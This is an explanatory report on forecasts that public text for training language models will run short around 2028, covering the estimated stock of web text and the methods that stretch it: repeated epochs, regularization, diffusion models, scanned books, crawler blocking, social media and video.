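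| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |

Meta trained the larger Llama 3 model on about 11 times as many tokens per parameter as the rule recommends, and the smaller one on more than 90 times as many. Developers overtrain small models more often than large ones because doing so wastes less compute.

With the same compute, raising the number of tokens per parameter fivefold requires about 2.2 (√5) times as much text and a model 2.2 times smaller. Villalobos and colleagues calculated how much a profit-seeking company would overtrain its models, assuming that customers buy more when a model is better and less when it is more expensive. Depending on how strongly customers react, the best choice ranged from almost no overtraining to about a hundredfold. They considered fivefold reasonable for the most advanced models but said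 the real figure was hard to predict.

### Estimating how much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) revised their forecast in *Will we run out of data?* and estimated the effective stock of public text. This is the amount useful for training after developers remove low-quality text, adjusted upward to account for training on the rest more than once.

They started with the indexed web, the pages that search engines can find. Google does not publish the size of its index, so they estimated it from how often words appear. If a word appears on 1 per cent of pages in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 2.5 billion pages containing it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. They repeated the calculation with 100 words, some common and some rare. The median estimate was also 250 billion pages, with a 95 per cent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

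At about 2,000 tokens per page, the indexed web contains an estimated 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The method may be inaccurate because Google's programming interface reports about twice as many results as its ordinary search page for the same words, and because the sample may contain too much English. English makes up about 45 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, but by another count only 20 per cent of the whole web. Correcting for this could raise the estimate by a factor of up to 2.25.

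Villalobos and colleagues estimated that only 10 to 40 per cent of this text is good enough to train on. Experiments suggested that training on the same text several times could be worth up to five times as much as training on it once. If 20 per cent is usable and repetition triples its value, 510 trillion tokens give an effective stock of about 306 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues put the effective stock at about 300 trillion, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

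They expected the stock to grow by between 0 and 10 per cent a year. The range included zero because Google's index had shown no steady growth over the previous decade, even though more people go online every year. One possible reason is that pages also disappear. Studies find that between 2 and 16 per cent of web links break each year. Google may also keep its index to a fixed size by dropping the least useful pages.

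### Why the forecast is for 2028

The forecast combines this stock with two equally weighted projections of demand. One extends the historical growth of training sets, which was 2.4 times a year. The other converts projected compute (C) into tokens (D) with D = √(20C/6). The two agree closely until about 2030, when limits on chips, electricity and money begin to slow growth in the compute projection.

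At the historical growth rate of 2.4 times a year, 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would become 24 trillion in 2025, 58 trillion in 2026, 138 trillion in 2027 and 332 trillion in 2028. The total would pass 400 trillion a few months later.

Projecting from compute gives almost the same date. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *The AI gold rush is hitting a 'bottleneck' that could spell disaster*, an Associated Press report (O'Brien, 2024), puts the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year. At that rate, compute would grow roughly a thousandfold in five years, reaching 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size would need the 400 trillion tokens calculated above. The effective stock, at 300 trillion tokens and growing 7 per cent a year, should reach 393 trillion by then.

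The forecast's median year for running out of text is 2028, with an 80 per cent interval of 2026 to 2032. Fivefold overtraining needs 2.2 times as much text, which is slightly less than one year's growth, so it brings the date forward by about a year. Hundredfold overtraining would need ten times as much text and bring the date forward to 2025.

In this forecast, text is "used up" in the year when a single training run would use as much text as the entire effective stock. The text would still be available to train other models, but from then on, a developer who bought more compute could not find a matching amount of new public text.

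### What changed between 2022 and 2024

The first version of the forecast gave a much earlier date. In it, Villalobos and colleagues divided text into low and high quality, counting text as high quality if it had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review, professional editing or votes from readers. They estimated the high-quality stock at about 9 trillion words, or roughly 11 trillion tokens. An accompanying post, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), gave median dates in 2024 for using up the high-quality stock. Low-quality text would last until sometime between 2030 and 2050.

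Meta's Llama 3 soon showed that the first estimate was too low. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than the estimated stock of all high-quality text, yet developers had not run out. Villalobos and colleagues explain in the revision that later research had found that carefully filtered ordinary web pages could make better training material than books and papers. This raised their estimate of good text about fivefold. Accounting for models training on the same text more than once raised it by another two to five times.

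The revision also estimated faster growth in demand, with training sets growing 2.4 times a year, compared with about 1.7 times (doubling every 15.8 months) in the first version. The much larger estimate of the stock outweighed this faster growth, so the forecast date moved from 2024 to 2028. The forecast deserves some caution because it moved four years in two years. Both large corrections to the stock came from finding that developers could do more with existing text, and further findings of that kind would move the date again.

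### Which assumptions matter most

Even a large error in the estimated stock of text has a modest effect on the date it runs out. With demand growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, doubling the stock would delay that date by less than ten months. If demand grew at that rate from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, a stock of 100 trillion would run out in 2026 and one of 1,000 trillion in 2029. Correcting for the possible excess of English would add about 11 months. Including social media posts and private messages would add about a year and a half, but would raise separate problems of access and privacy.

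The growth rate has a larger effect. At the first version's growth rate of 1.7 times a year, training sets would not reach 400 trillion tokens until 2031. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the forecast, elsewhere gives the rate as 3.7 times a year, which would bring the date forward to late 2026. Growth also depends on money. The compute projection includes scenarios in which developers spend up to 1 per cent of the world's economic output on a single training run. If investors fund much less than that, text will last longer because developers will not be able to afford to train on all of it.

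The forecast also depends on developers continuing to want more text for each new model. Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist not involved in the work, told O'Brien that developers do not necessarily need larger and larger models, because they can also train models for particular tasks. Better training methods could also reduce the need for text. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute required for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Part of that reduction comes from using text more efficiently, but they did not know how much. If most of it does, better methods could make up for the lack of new text.

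### What the forecasters expected to happen next

Villalobos and colleagues thought that developers would probably overcome the limit. In 2022 they called their own assumptions "unrealistic" because they had left out any major improvement in how efficiently models use data. They polled members of their team and estimated a chance of only about 20 per cent that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the forecasters, sounded more worried when he spoke to O'Brien in 2024, calling the limit "a serious bottleneck". But the revised paper still concluded that developers would probably find a way around it.

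The simplest response would be to keep enlarging models without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that, with a fixed stock of 300 trillion tokens, this could match the improvement from up to a hundredfold increase in compute with unlimited text. But it would require 100 to 1,000 times more compute, and progress would slow for three to six years before levelling off. It would level off because, in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the text term for 300 trillion tokens stays at 0.036 however large the model becomes.

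Paying people to write more would be too expensive to help much. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, about as much as Common Crawl holds, but their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. General pretraining is affordable only because people write for other reasons. Once that supply ran short, buying more text would be even less practical than interviewing experts had been in the 1980s, though a smaller amount of writing on chosen subjects might still be worth paying for.

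Villalobos and colleagues hoped instead that text written by models, other kinds of data and more efficient training would make up for the shortage. They expected developers to put far more effort into these once text became scarce, because the leading laboratories had so far spent much less on data than on compute. That expectation is reasonable, but the paper's case that the effort would succeed was mostly qualitative. It cited good results from model-written material in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the answers, and mixed results elsewhere.

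### Dataset sizes disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that leading models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, and notes claims by prominent researchers that the best human text has already run out. If the largest training sets grew 2.4 times a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would reach 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026, so the disclosed sizes are consistent with the forecast. Growth of 3.7 times a year would bring them to about 137 trillion by 2026, which is harder to reconcile with the disclosed sizes. Those sizes are also far below the 300 trillion tokens that hundredfold overtraining would have used up by 2025.

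There is some evidence that careful selection can reduce the amount of text a model needs. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 on substantially fewer tokens than other leading models after removing duplicates and choosing the better material. Stanford HAI calls Olmo 3's results competitive, although Stanford HAI's chart for a 2025 mathematics competition shows the model at 78.1 per cent and four commercial models above 91 per cent.

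The published record is incomplete because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, training-set sizes or training times of several of their most compute-intensive models. The recent models in Stanford HAI's chart of training-set sizes come largely from Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, along with Meta and the Allen Institute. These developers may not be typical of the companies that spend the most on compute.

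Outsiders can still estimate a model's training compute, for example from the chips used, and Stanford HAI finds that compute has continued to rise. But compute alone does not show how much text the developer used. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the estimate for GPT-4, would use about 41 trillion tokens under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 91 trillion with fivefold overtraining, and 408 trillion with hundredfold overtraining. The lowest figure is about a seventh of the effective stock, and the highest exceeds the whole stock.

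## Training longer on the same text, 2023 to 2026

Developers of early large language models usually trained on each token only once. When fresh text runs short, the simplest response is to train on the old text again. Researchers call each full pass through the text an epoch. The forecast that text would run out in 2028 already accounted for repeated training.

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of training on repeated text. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to almost 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens of web text. Some models were trained only on fresh text, while others were trained with the same compute on a smaller part of that text, repeated to reach the same total number of tokens.

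Training on the same text four times was nearly as good as training on fresh text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with an error only 0.5 per cent higher than a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion tokens. In a separate set of runs, repeating text up to four times made no significant difference to scores on 19 language tasks.

### What four and forty epochs are worth

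From these runs, Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have taught a model as much:

D' = U + U·R*·(1 − exp(−R/R*)).

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repetitions, which is one less than the number of epochs. R*, estimated at 15.4 from the training runs, sets how quickly repeated text loses its value.

With four epochs, R is 3 and D' is 3.73U, so the three repetitions add almost as much as three new collections of the same size would. With forty epochs, R is 39 and D' is 15.2U, so ten times the compute yields only about four times the effective data. By the fortieth epoch, a token is worth about 8 per cent of a fresh one. D' cannot exceed 16.4U, however long training continues.

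That ceiling is uncertain, because other groups who fitted the same formula to ordinary language models got quite different values of R*. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports an R* of about 31, which puts the ceiling at about 32 times the unique text. *When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.4, which puts it at 5.4 times. The value of the first few repetitions depends much less on R*. Even with an R* of 4.4, four epochs are worth 3.2 times the unique text.

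### Why repetition stops helping

A model can lower its error on text it has already seen by learning patterns that also hold elsewhere or by memorizing the text. After enough epochs, a model might complete "The culture grew a gram-negative anaerobic rod, probably" with "Bacteroides" because it has memorized the case report it came from, without learning anything more about bacteria. Its error on the training text keeps falling while its error on new text rises, which is called overfitting.

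In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the same 75 million tokens for 100 epochs. Its error on new text was lowest at epoch 16 and rose for the rest of the run. The formula for effective data cannot describe this rise because effective data, D', never falls as training continues. Muennighoff and colleagues also excluded most of the runs that got worse when they fitted the formula.

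Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore added an overfitting penalty to the scaling law. The penalty grows with the number of epochs and the size of the model, and shrinks as the amount of unique text grows. Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended spending most extra compute on more epochs, but Lovelace and colleagues find that beyond a certain amount of compute, a larger model trained for fewer epochs does better. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, accounts for both overfitting and the price of data. Under his formula, as data becomes more expensive, it is better to use a smaller collection and train for more epochs.

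A model does not always become less useful when its error on new text rises. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models kept improving on test questions after this error had started to rise. This can happen because a few very confident mistakes can raise the average error a great deal without changing many answers.

### Stronger regularization and ensembles

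Regularization methods discourage overfitting. The most common is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step of training. Patterns that recur in many documents cause training to enlarge the relevant parameters again, while parameters that help with only a single passage tend to keep shrinking.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how good a model could become with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best weight decay for the larger model was 3.2, about thirty times the usual value. With weight decay tuned in this way, larger models again did better than smaller ones. The tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model matched what ordinary training would achieve with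 2.09 times as much text.

They gained more from an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models. Each model was trained on the same text, but with different random starting parameters and a different order of documents. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models had the same effect as training on 3.75 times as much text. The paper's better-known figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models.

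An ensemble of five models takes five times as much compute to run as one of its members. Kim and colleagues avoided most of this extra compute by training a single small model on text that an ensemble had generated. The small model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage.

They also report a 17.5-fold gain in a test on mathematics, but that figure is less convincing because part of the gain comes from tuning that the comparison model did not receive. An ensemble of eight models, each given further training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6 per cent on three tests. A single model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 per cent, but it used another group's training settings, while the ensemble used improved ones. Adjusting the parameters after smaller batches of text had raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent,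 before any models were combined.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes how to set weight decay without a search at full scale. The best value rises with model size and the number of epochs, and falls with more unique text. On 100 million tokens, the earlier recipe's error reached a low of 3.35 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and then rose. With better settings and ensembles, the error kept falling, to just under 3.20 at 10²⁰ FLOP.

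### Diffusion models and altered text

An ordinary language model is trained on the same next-token predictions in every epoch. A diffusion language model instead learns to predict a random selection of hidden tokens in each passage, using the text on both sides. The selection changes between epochs, so one might hide "Bacteroides" in the case report and another "gram-negative". This makes it harder for the model to memorize a single sequence of answers.

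Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 models of each kind. On 100 million tokens, the best ordinary model reached an error of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. For diffusion models, R* was about 500, and repeated text was almost as good as fresh text for about 100 epochs. But diffusion models need far more compute to catch up with ordinary models, and the amount they need grows about 150-fold when there is ten times as much unique text.

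The largest tests also favoured diffusion. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained a diffusion model with 2.3 billion parameters on 500 million tokens, and it beat the best ordinary model on seven of nine benchmarks. Ni and colleagues trained a diffusion model and an ordinary one, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 epochs. The diffusion model overtook the ordinary one on programming tests.

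In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the same group predicted that a 10-billion-parameter diffusion model could train on the same trillion tokens about 1,100 times before overfitting. The group did not train this model. Training it would take roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the estimate for GPT-4, even though the model is fairly small. The paper also found that with a single epoch and equal compute, diffusion models need two to five times as much text as ordinary ones, so switching to them too early would make a shortage worse.

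Much of diffusion's advantage seems to come from comparing it with poorly regularized ordinary models. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two at 257 million parameters. At the usual weight decay, the ordinary model's error was 3.88 and the diffusion model's was 3.60. With strong weight decay, the errors were 3.42 and 3.48. The diffusion figures are upper bounds, so Xu and colleagues consider these last two results about equal. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) also reports that ordinary models can match diffusion's benefit with suitable regularization, and attributes most of that benefit to randomly hiding tokens.

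Ordinary models can also train on altered text. Xu and colleagues trained a model to predict each next token twice, once from the original passage and once with some of the earlier tokens hidden. Added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. Chen and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, reversed some passages, and sometimes had the model predict a token further ahead. The best combination lowered the error from 4.015 to 3.805. But they used a weight decay of only 0.033, so stronger weight decay might have achieved part of the improvement.

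### Sparse models

Wu and colleagues tried to slow overfitting by using only some of a model's possible connections at a time. During training, they repeatedly removed the weakest connections and added others at random, which spread the learning over a larger pool of parameters. With half the connections inactive, R* rose from 4.4 to 6.9, raising the maximum effective data from 5.4 to 7.9 times the unique text.

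Other kinds of sparsity may not help. Ni and colleagues tested "mixture of experts" models, which send each token through only part of the network. These did worst among the ordinary models the team trained on a billion unique tokens.

### How far the experiments are from the largest models

The experiments on getting past the limits of plain repetition used far less unique text than the tens of trillions of tokens that the leading models were trained on.

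| Method | Source | Largest model tested | Most unique text | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay and ensembles | Kim and colleagues | Five models of 1.4 billion parameters | 1.6 billion tokens | Worth 3.75 times the text, at 200 million tokens |
| Better settings and ensembles | Baron and colleagues | 398 million parameters per model | 400 million tokens | Error down from 3.35 to just under 3.20, at 100 million tokens |
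| Diffusion | Prabhudesai and colleagues | About 2.5 billion parameters | 500 million tokens | Error of 3.55 against 3.71, at 100 million tokens |
| Diffusion | Ni and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | 10 billion tokens in the longest runs | Worth over 3 times the text, at 500 million tokens |
| Hiding some tokens | Xu and colleagues | 1.4 billion parameters | 400 million tokens | Worth 1.3 times the text |
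| Altering the text | Chen and colleagues | 150 million parameters | 75 million tokens | Error down from 4.015 to 3.805 |
| Sparse training | Wu and colleagues | Equivalent to 7.7 billion parameters | 2.6 billion tokens | R* up from 4.4 to 6.9 |

There is also evidence that larger models can benefit from training on the same text for a few epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues point to Galactica, a model with 120 billion parameters. Its developers trained it for 4.25 epochs, and its error on new text fell throughout. But they did not train a comparison model on fresh text, so Galactica does not show how much worse repeated text is than fresh text.

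The more ambitious methods also need enormous compute for each token of text. Baron and colleagues' rule of thumb is that, for U tokens of text, training a second model for an ensemble becomes worthwhile when compute exceeds about 14,000 × U^1.9 FLOP. For 100 million tokens, that is about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a small amount. For 100 trillion tokens, it is about 6 × 10³⁰, over a hundred times the compute of the training run projected for 2028. Even if compute kept growing fourfold a year, developers would not reach that level until about 2031. The rule comes from experiments with at most 400 million tokens, so this is a very rough extrapolation, but it suggests that ensembles would come too late to help when text first runs short.

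### Choosing better text

Developers can also get more from a fixed stock of text by training on the best part of it, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo 3. Olmo 3's results do not show how much this selection contributed, because the model differs from its rivals in much more than pretraining text. Performance in the mathematics competition, where it trailed the commercial models, also depends heavily on post-training.

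Muennighoff and colleagues tested selection more directly, using models with 4.2 billion parameters and a fixed total of 84 billion training tokens. In one test, they made almost two passes through the quarter of the text that a model trained on Wikipedia could predict best. This improved results on language tasks. In another, they removed overlapping passages and made four passes through the remaining 21 billion tokens, which did not help. They suggest that removing duplicates may have benefits their tasks could not detect, such as less memorization.

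Selection works well with repetition. If a developer keeps the best quarter of a collection and trains on it for four epochs, the effective amount of text is 0.25 × 3.73, or 93 per cent of the original, and all of it is higher quality. Repeating only a few selected documents is riskier. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeating 0.1 per cent of the training data a hundred times made a model significantly worse.

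It can also be hard to tell which text is best. Ni and colleagues trained models on text of low, medium and high quality. Models trained on higher-quality text scored better on benchmarks, but those trained on medium-quality text had the lowest error on new text. A developer who chose by error alone would have missed the text that led to the best benchmark scores.

### How many years better use of text could buy

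If training sets grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, using text k times as efficiently postpones the shortage by ln k / ln 2.4 years. A 1.3-fold gain, like the one from hiding tokens, delays it by less than four months. The 3.75-fold gain from an ensemble would delay it by a year and a half, and a tenfold gain would delay it by 2.6 years.

Training for four epochs would also delay the text shortage by a year and a half compared with training once, but the 2028 forecast already includes most of that delay. The gain from ensembles would be additional, since Kim and colleagues measured it against models that already repeated their text. If that gain held at full scale and developers could afford the ensembles, the forecast date would move to 2029 or 2030. Adding diffusion would probably not bring another threefold gain, because diffusion and strong weight decay largely address the same problem.

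Steady progress would help more than a single breakthrough. If developers used text 1.5 times as efficiently each year as the year before, starting from 2024, their needs would grow only 1.6-fold a year, rising from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to 300 trillion in 2031 instead of 2028. To postpone the shortage indefinitely, they would have to improve efficiency 2.4-fold every year.

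## Books, private text, images and video as further sources, 2023 to 2026

Developers can also look outside the indexed web for material that people have already made, such as printed books, private messages, photographs and video. Even doubling the stock would delay the forecast date by less than ten months, so a new source would have to be enormous to change the date much.

### Printed books

In early 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began a secret programme to buy and scan printed books. In an internal document, staff described it as an effort to "destructively scan all the books in the world". Price (2026) reproduces this passage from the Washington Post in *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions*. The company spent tens of millions of dollars on potentially millions of books, according to Audible's *The quest to 'destructively scan' all the world's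 books*, a podcast description based on the court filings. Workers sliced off the spines and scanned the pages. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese article on the trade, reports that a contractor proposed scanning between 500,000 and 2 million books in about six months.

Amazon scans books in the same way. 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* describes how reporters hid a tracking device in a rare book and followed it to an Amazon site in Las Vegas.

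The evidence for a wider trade through middlemen is weaker. ISBNdb, a book database company, advertised bulk purchases of between 1,000 and 1 million books, according to Fortune (2026). It promoted old books as containing no machine-written text, according to 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books*. 404 Media later reported that ISBNdb had withdrawn the offer, called it a test of market interest, and told customers it had never bought, scanned or sold a book for AI training.

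Books contain less text than one might expect. The 301 books that Villalobos and colleagues sampled averaged about 587,000 characters, or roughly 141,000 tokens. Two million books of that length hold about 280 billion tokens, less than 2 per cent of what Meta used to train Llama 3. TMTPost puts ISBNdb's catalogue at 111 million books. Scanning them all would yield about 16 trillion tokens, though the real total would be lower because different editions of a book have separate entries. Even if all this text were usable and repetition tripled its value, it would delay the shortage by only about two months.

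Books may still be worth buying for their content. TMTPost lists local histories, old monographs and works in minority languages among the titles bought, and much of this material may never have been online. But if a model needs thousands of examples to learn a fact, it may not learn much from one scanned copy of a town's history.

### What a book costs

Anthropic downloaded millions of books from pirate websites before it started buying books, and three authors sued in 2024. Judge William Alsup ruled in 2025 that training on copyrighted books was legal but that acquiring them from pirate sites was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, and another judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. It pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

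The settlement compensated authors for piracy, so its $3,000 per book is a poor guide to the price of lawful training text. At 141,000 tokens per book, that rate is about $21,000 per million tokens, or roughly $320 billion for 15 trillion tokens. Anthropic's spending on Project Panama suggests a cost nearer $10 a book. TMTPost also reports that AI companies offer about $10 for a permanent licence to train on a book, which an executive at the publisher Packt called economically unattractive. At $10 each, 111 million books would cost about $1.1 billion. A large developer could afford this, so the number of books is a tighter limit than their price.

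The law could still change what AI companies pay for books. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) notes that Alsup's ruling lets companies train on books they acquired legally, and that dozens of other copyright suits are pending. The settlement sets no precedent for those suits, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals against it. In July 2026, according to TMTPost, the publishers Hachette, Cengage and Elsevier and the novelist Scott Turow sued Google. They argue that publishers who let Google use their books for limited purposes, such as Google Books, did not agree to let it train commercial AI models on them.

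### Websites that block crawlers

Website owners are closing off some existing text while developers look for new sources. Developers collect web text with crawlers, which are programs that visit pages and copy them. An owner can use a file called robots.txt to name crawlers and list the parts of the site they should avoid. Crawlers that comply read this file before copying, but others can ignore it because it is only a request. Crawlers an owner might name include GPTBot, which belongs to OpenAI, and CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl.

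Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, audited 14,000 web domains behind three public training collections for the Data Provenance Initiative. They used archived copies of each site to track its rules monthly from 2016 to April 2024. In mid-2023, about 1 per cent of the tokens in the collections came from sites that fully blocked at least one AI organization's crawler. By April 2024 the share was 5 to 7 per cent. Among the largest sources, it had risen from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent, and was nearly 45 per cent for news sites in that group.

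These shares overstate what any one developer lost, because a site that blocked only OpenAI counted as restricted for everyone. In the largest sources of one collection, sites blocked OpenAI from 25.9 per cent of tokens, Anthropic from 13.3 per cent and Google's AI crawler from 9.8 per cent. Terms of service were stricter, restricting the use of 45 to 55 per cent of all tokens in the three collections, but Longpre and colleagues say most crawlers ignore them.

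Later counts vary widely because researchers looked at different sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6 per cent of the top million websites and 25.2 per cent of the top thousand blocked GPTBot in August and September 2025. IPTC, a standards body for news media, reports in *AI preferences and opt-out signals* that 41.3 per cent of the sites it crawls block CCBot. Blocking varies with a site's quality as well as its size. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) that 60 per cent of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites.

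Ordinary websites block far less. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries and found that between 0.7 per cent (Germany) and 3.8 per cent (the Czech Republic) opted out of AI training. He took his lists from Common Crawl, which leaves out sites that block its crawler. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, 4.3 per cent of sites opted out, and he estimates that the Common Crawl list missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs.

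Many owners never made the choice, since platform and hosting defaults accounted for 78 per cent of Czech opt-outs. Where a company turned the setting on for its customers, 60 to 95 per cent of their sites opted out, compared with at most 2.1 per cent where owners had to turn it on themselves. A few companies could therefore close or reopen a large part of the web to AI training by changing a default. Cloudflare, which about 20 per cent of websites use, began blocking training crawlers by default for new domains in 2025. By September 2026, 17 per cent of its sites blocked AI training, according to Rijo (2026) in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*.

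So far these blocks have had little effect on the total supply. If developers lost 7 per cent of the web's text, the forecast date would come forward by about a month. If they also obeyed terms of service covering 45 per cent of it, the date would come forward by about eight months. They would still have the copies they made before the blocks. They lose more new material, mainly from news sites, forums and social media, which account for most of the restrictions. Even so, some of this material is still collected, because much scraping is undeclared. Digiday's *Media Briefing* describes a "gray" crawling economy much larger than the declared one.

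### Licences from publishers

Publishers also use blocking to bargain. Neil Vogel, chief executive of the magazine publisher People Inc, told investors that AI companies were "really coming to the table" because his company could block them, according to Press Gazette's *Cloudflare says bot blocking is fuelling publisher AI deals*. He could not block Google, which used the same crawler for search and AI. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, of Cloudflare, count more than 50 deals between publishers and AI companies since 2023 in the Japanese version of *Content Independence Day, one year on*. Cloudflare sells the blocking tools, so it has an interest in presenting them as effective.

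Most of this licensing restores access to text that crawlers could once copy for free, so it adds little to the stock of training text. Some of it covers uses other than training. Cloudflare is moving towards a scheme that pays publishers when their material appears in an AI system's answer, which rewards recent and accurate information more than volume.

### Social media and private messages

Closed platforms hold far more text than books do. Villalobos and colleagues estimated Facebook's stock from 3 billion users who each write an average of one post and five comments a month. This gave about 10 trillion tokens a year, or 100 trillion over ten years. They made similar estimates for Instagram, Twitter and Reddit, then divided each platform's estimate by its share of web traffic to get a total for all platforms. The results ranged from 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens, with a geometric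 mean of 760 trillion. They consider these figures accurate only to within a factor of ten.

Private messages may add another quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens. In 2020 people sent 100 billion messages a day through the apps Meta now owns. Villalobos and colleagues took the average message to be 5.66 words and converted this to 4.5 tokens, which gives 165 trillion tokens a year. At 0.8 words per token, 5.66 words is about 7 tokens, so their total may be too low by more than a third.

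Posts and messages together would add a year and a half only if developers could use them all, which Villalobos and colleagues doubted. Training on the messages would be a grave breach of privacy, because people wrote them without expecting this use. The text is probably lower in quality than ordinary web pages. It is also split among competing companies, so no single training run could include it all.

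Meta could still benefit from the text on its own platforms. Facebook and Instagram hold about 108 trillion tokens by these estimates. If 10 to 40 per cent were usable, as on the web, Meta would have 11 to 43 trillion extra tokens, comparable with a recent training set.

### The shortage of Chinese text

The amount of web text varies greatly between languages. Stan (2026), in *China’s new AI bottleneck isn’t chips*, cites a count in which Chinese makes up 1.3 per cent of web content and English nearly half. If that share holds for the 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web, about 6.6 trillion are Chinese before any filtering. Even all of that text would be less than half of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

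Estimates of how much of the web is in each language are unreliable, as the conflicting figures for English show. Still, Chinese developers have a particular difficulty because much Chinese writing is on WeChat and Douyin, which do not share it with outside developers. Some Chinese publishers have also begun to forbid AI training on their work.

In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build checked training datasets by 2028, covering manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, agriculture, self-driving vehicles and robotics. These might help Chinese models with industrial work but would add little general Chinese prose. Developers can partly make up for that by training on other languages, since a model can learn chemistry or programming from English text, but this will not teach it facts about Chinese life that people have recorded only in Chinese.

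### Turning images and video into tokens

Before a language model can train on an image, software has to turn it into a sequence of tokens. A common method divides the image into a grid of squares and converts the colours in each square into a list of numbers, which the model treats as a token. A 14-by-14 grid therefore produces 196 tokens. Some systems also match each square to the nearest entry in a fixed set of visual patterns, so that the model can learn to predict the next pattern as it predicts the next word. For video, software samples still frames and converts each in the same way.

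Neighbouring squares often look alike, so 196 image tokens contain much less information than 196 text tokens. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that an image carries at least as much information as three text tokens. They take the geometric mean of three and several hundred, and settle on about 30 text tokens per image. If people take a trillion photographs a year, ten years of photographs contain as much information as 300 trillion text tokens. Developers could collect less than this, because not all photographs are published.

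Villalobos and colleagues based their video estimate on the 500 hours that people upload to YouTube every minute, about a trillion seconds a year. They counted each second as one image, and assumed ten years of uploads and that YouTube holds 7 per cent of all video. Their published total is 1,350 trillion tokens. But 30 tokens a second would give about 4,050 trillion, and the published figure matches ten tokens a second. They also suggest that most of the useful information in video may be in the speech. Nonstop speech at 160 words a minute produces 3.3 tokens a second, which would give a total of about 450 trillion.

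The delays below assume that training sets keep growing 2.4 times a year and that a token from each source is as useful as one from the indexed web.

| Source added to the indexed web | Estimated tokens | Delay to the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 300 trillion | 6 months |
| Closed platforms | 760 trillion | 1 year |
| Private messages | 1,000 trillion | 1.2 years |
| Video | 1,350 trillion | 1.5 years |
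| All four | 3,410 trillion | 2.3 years |

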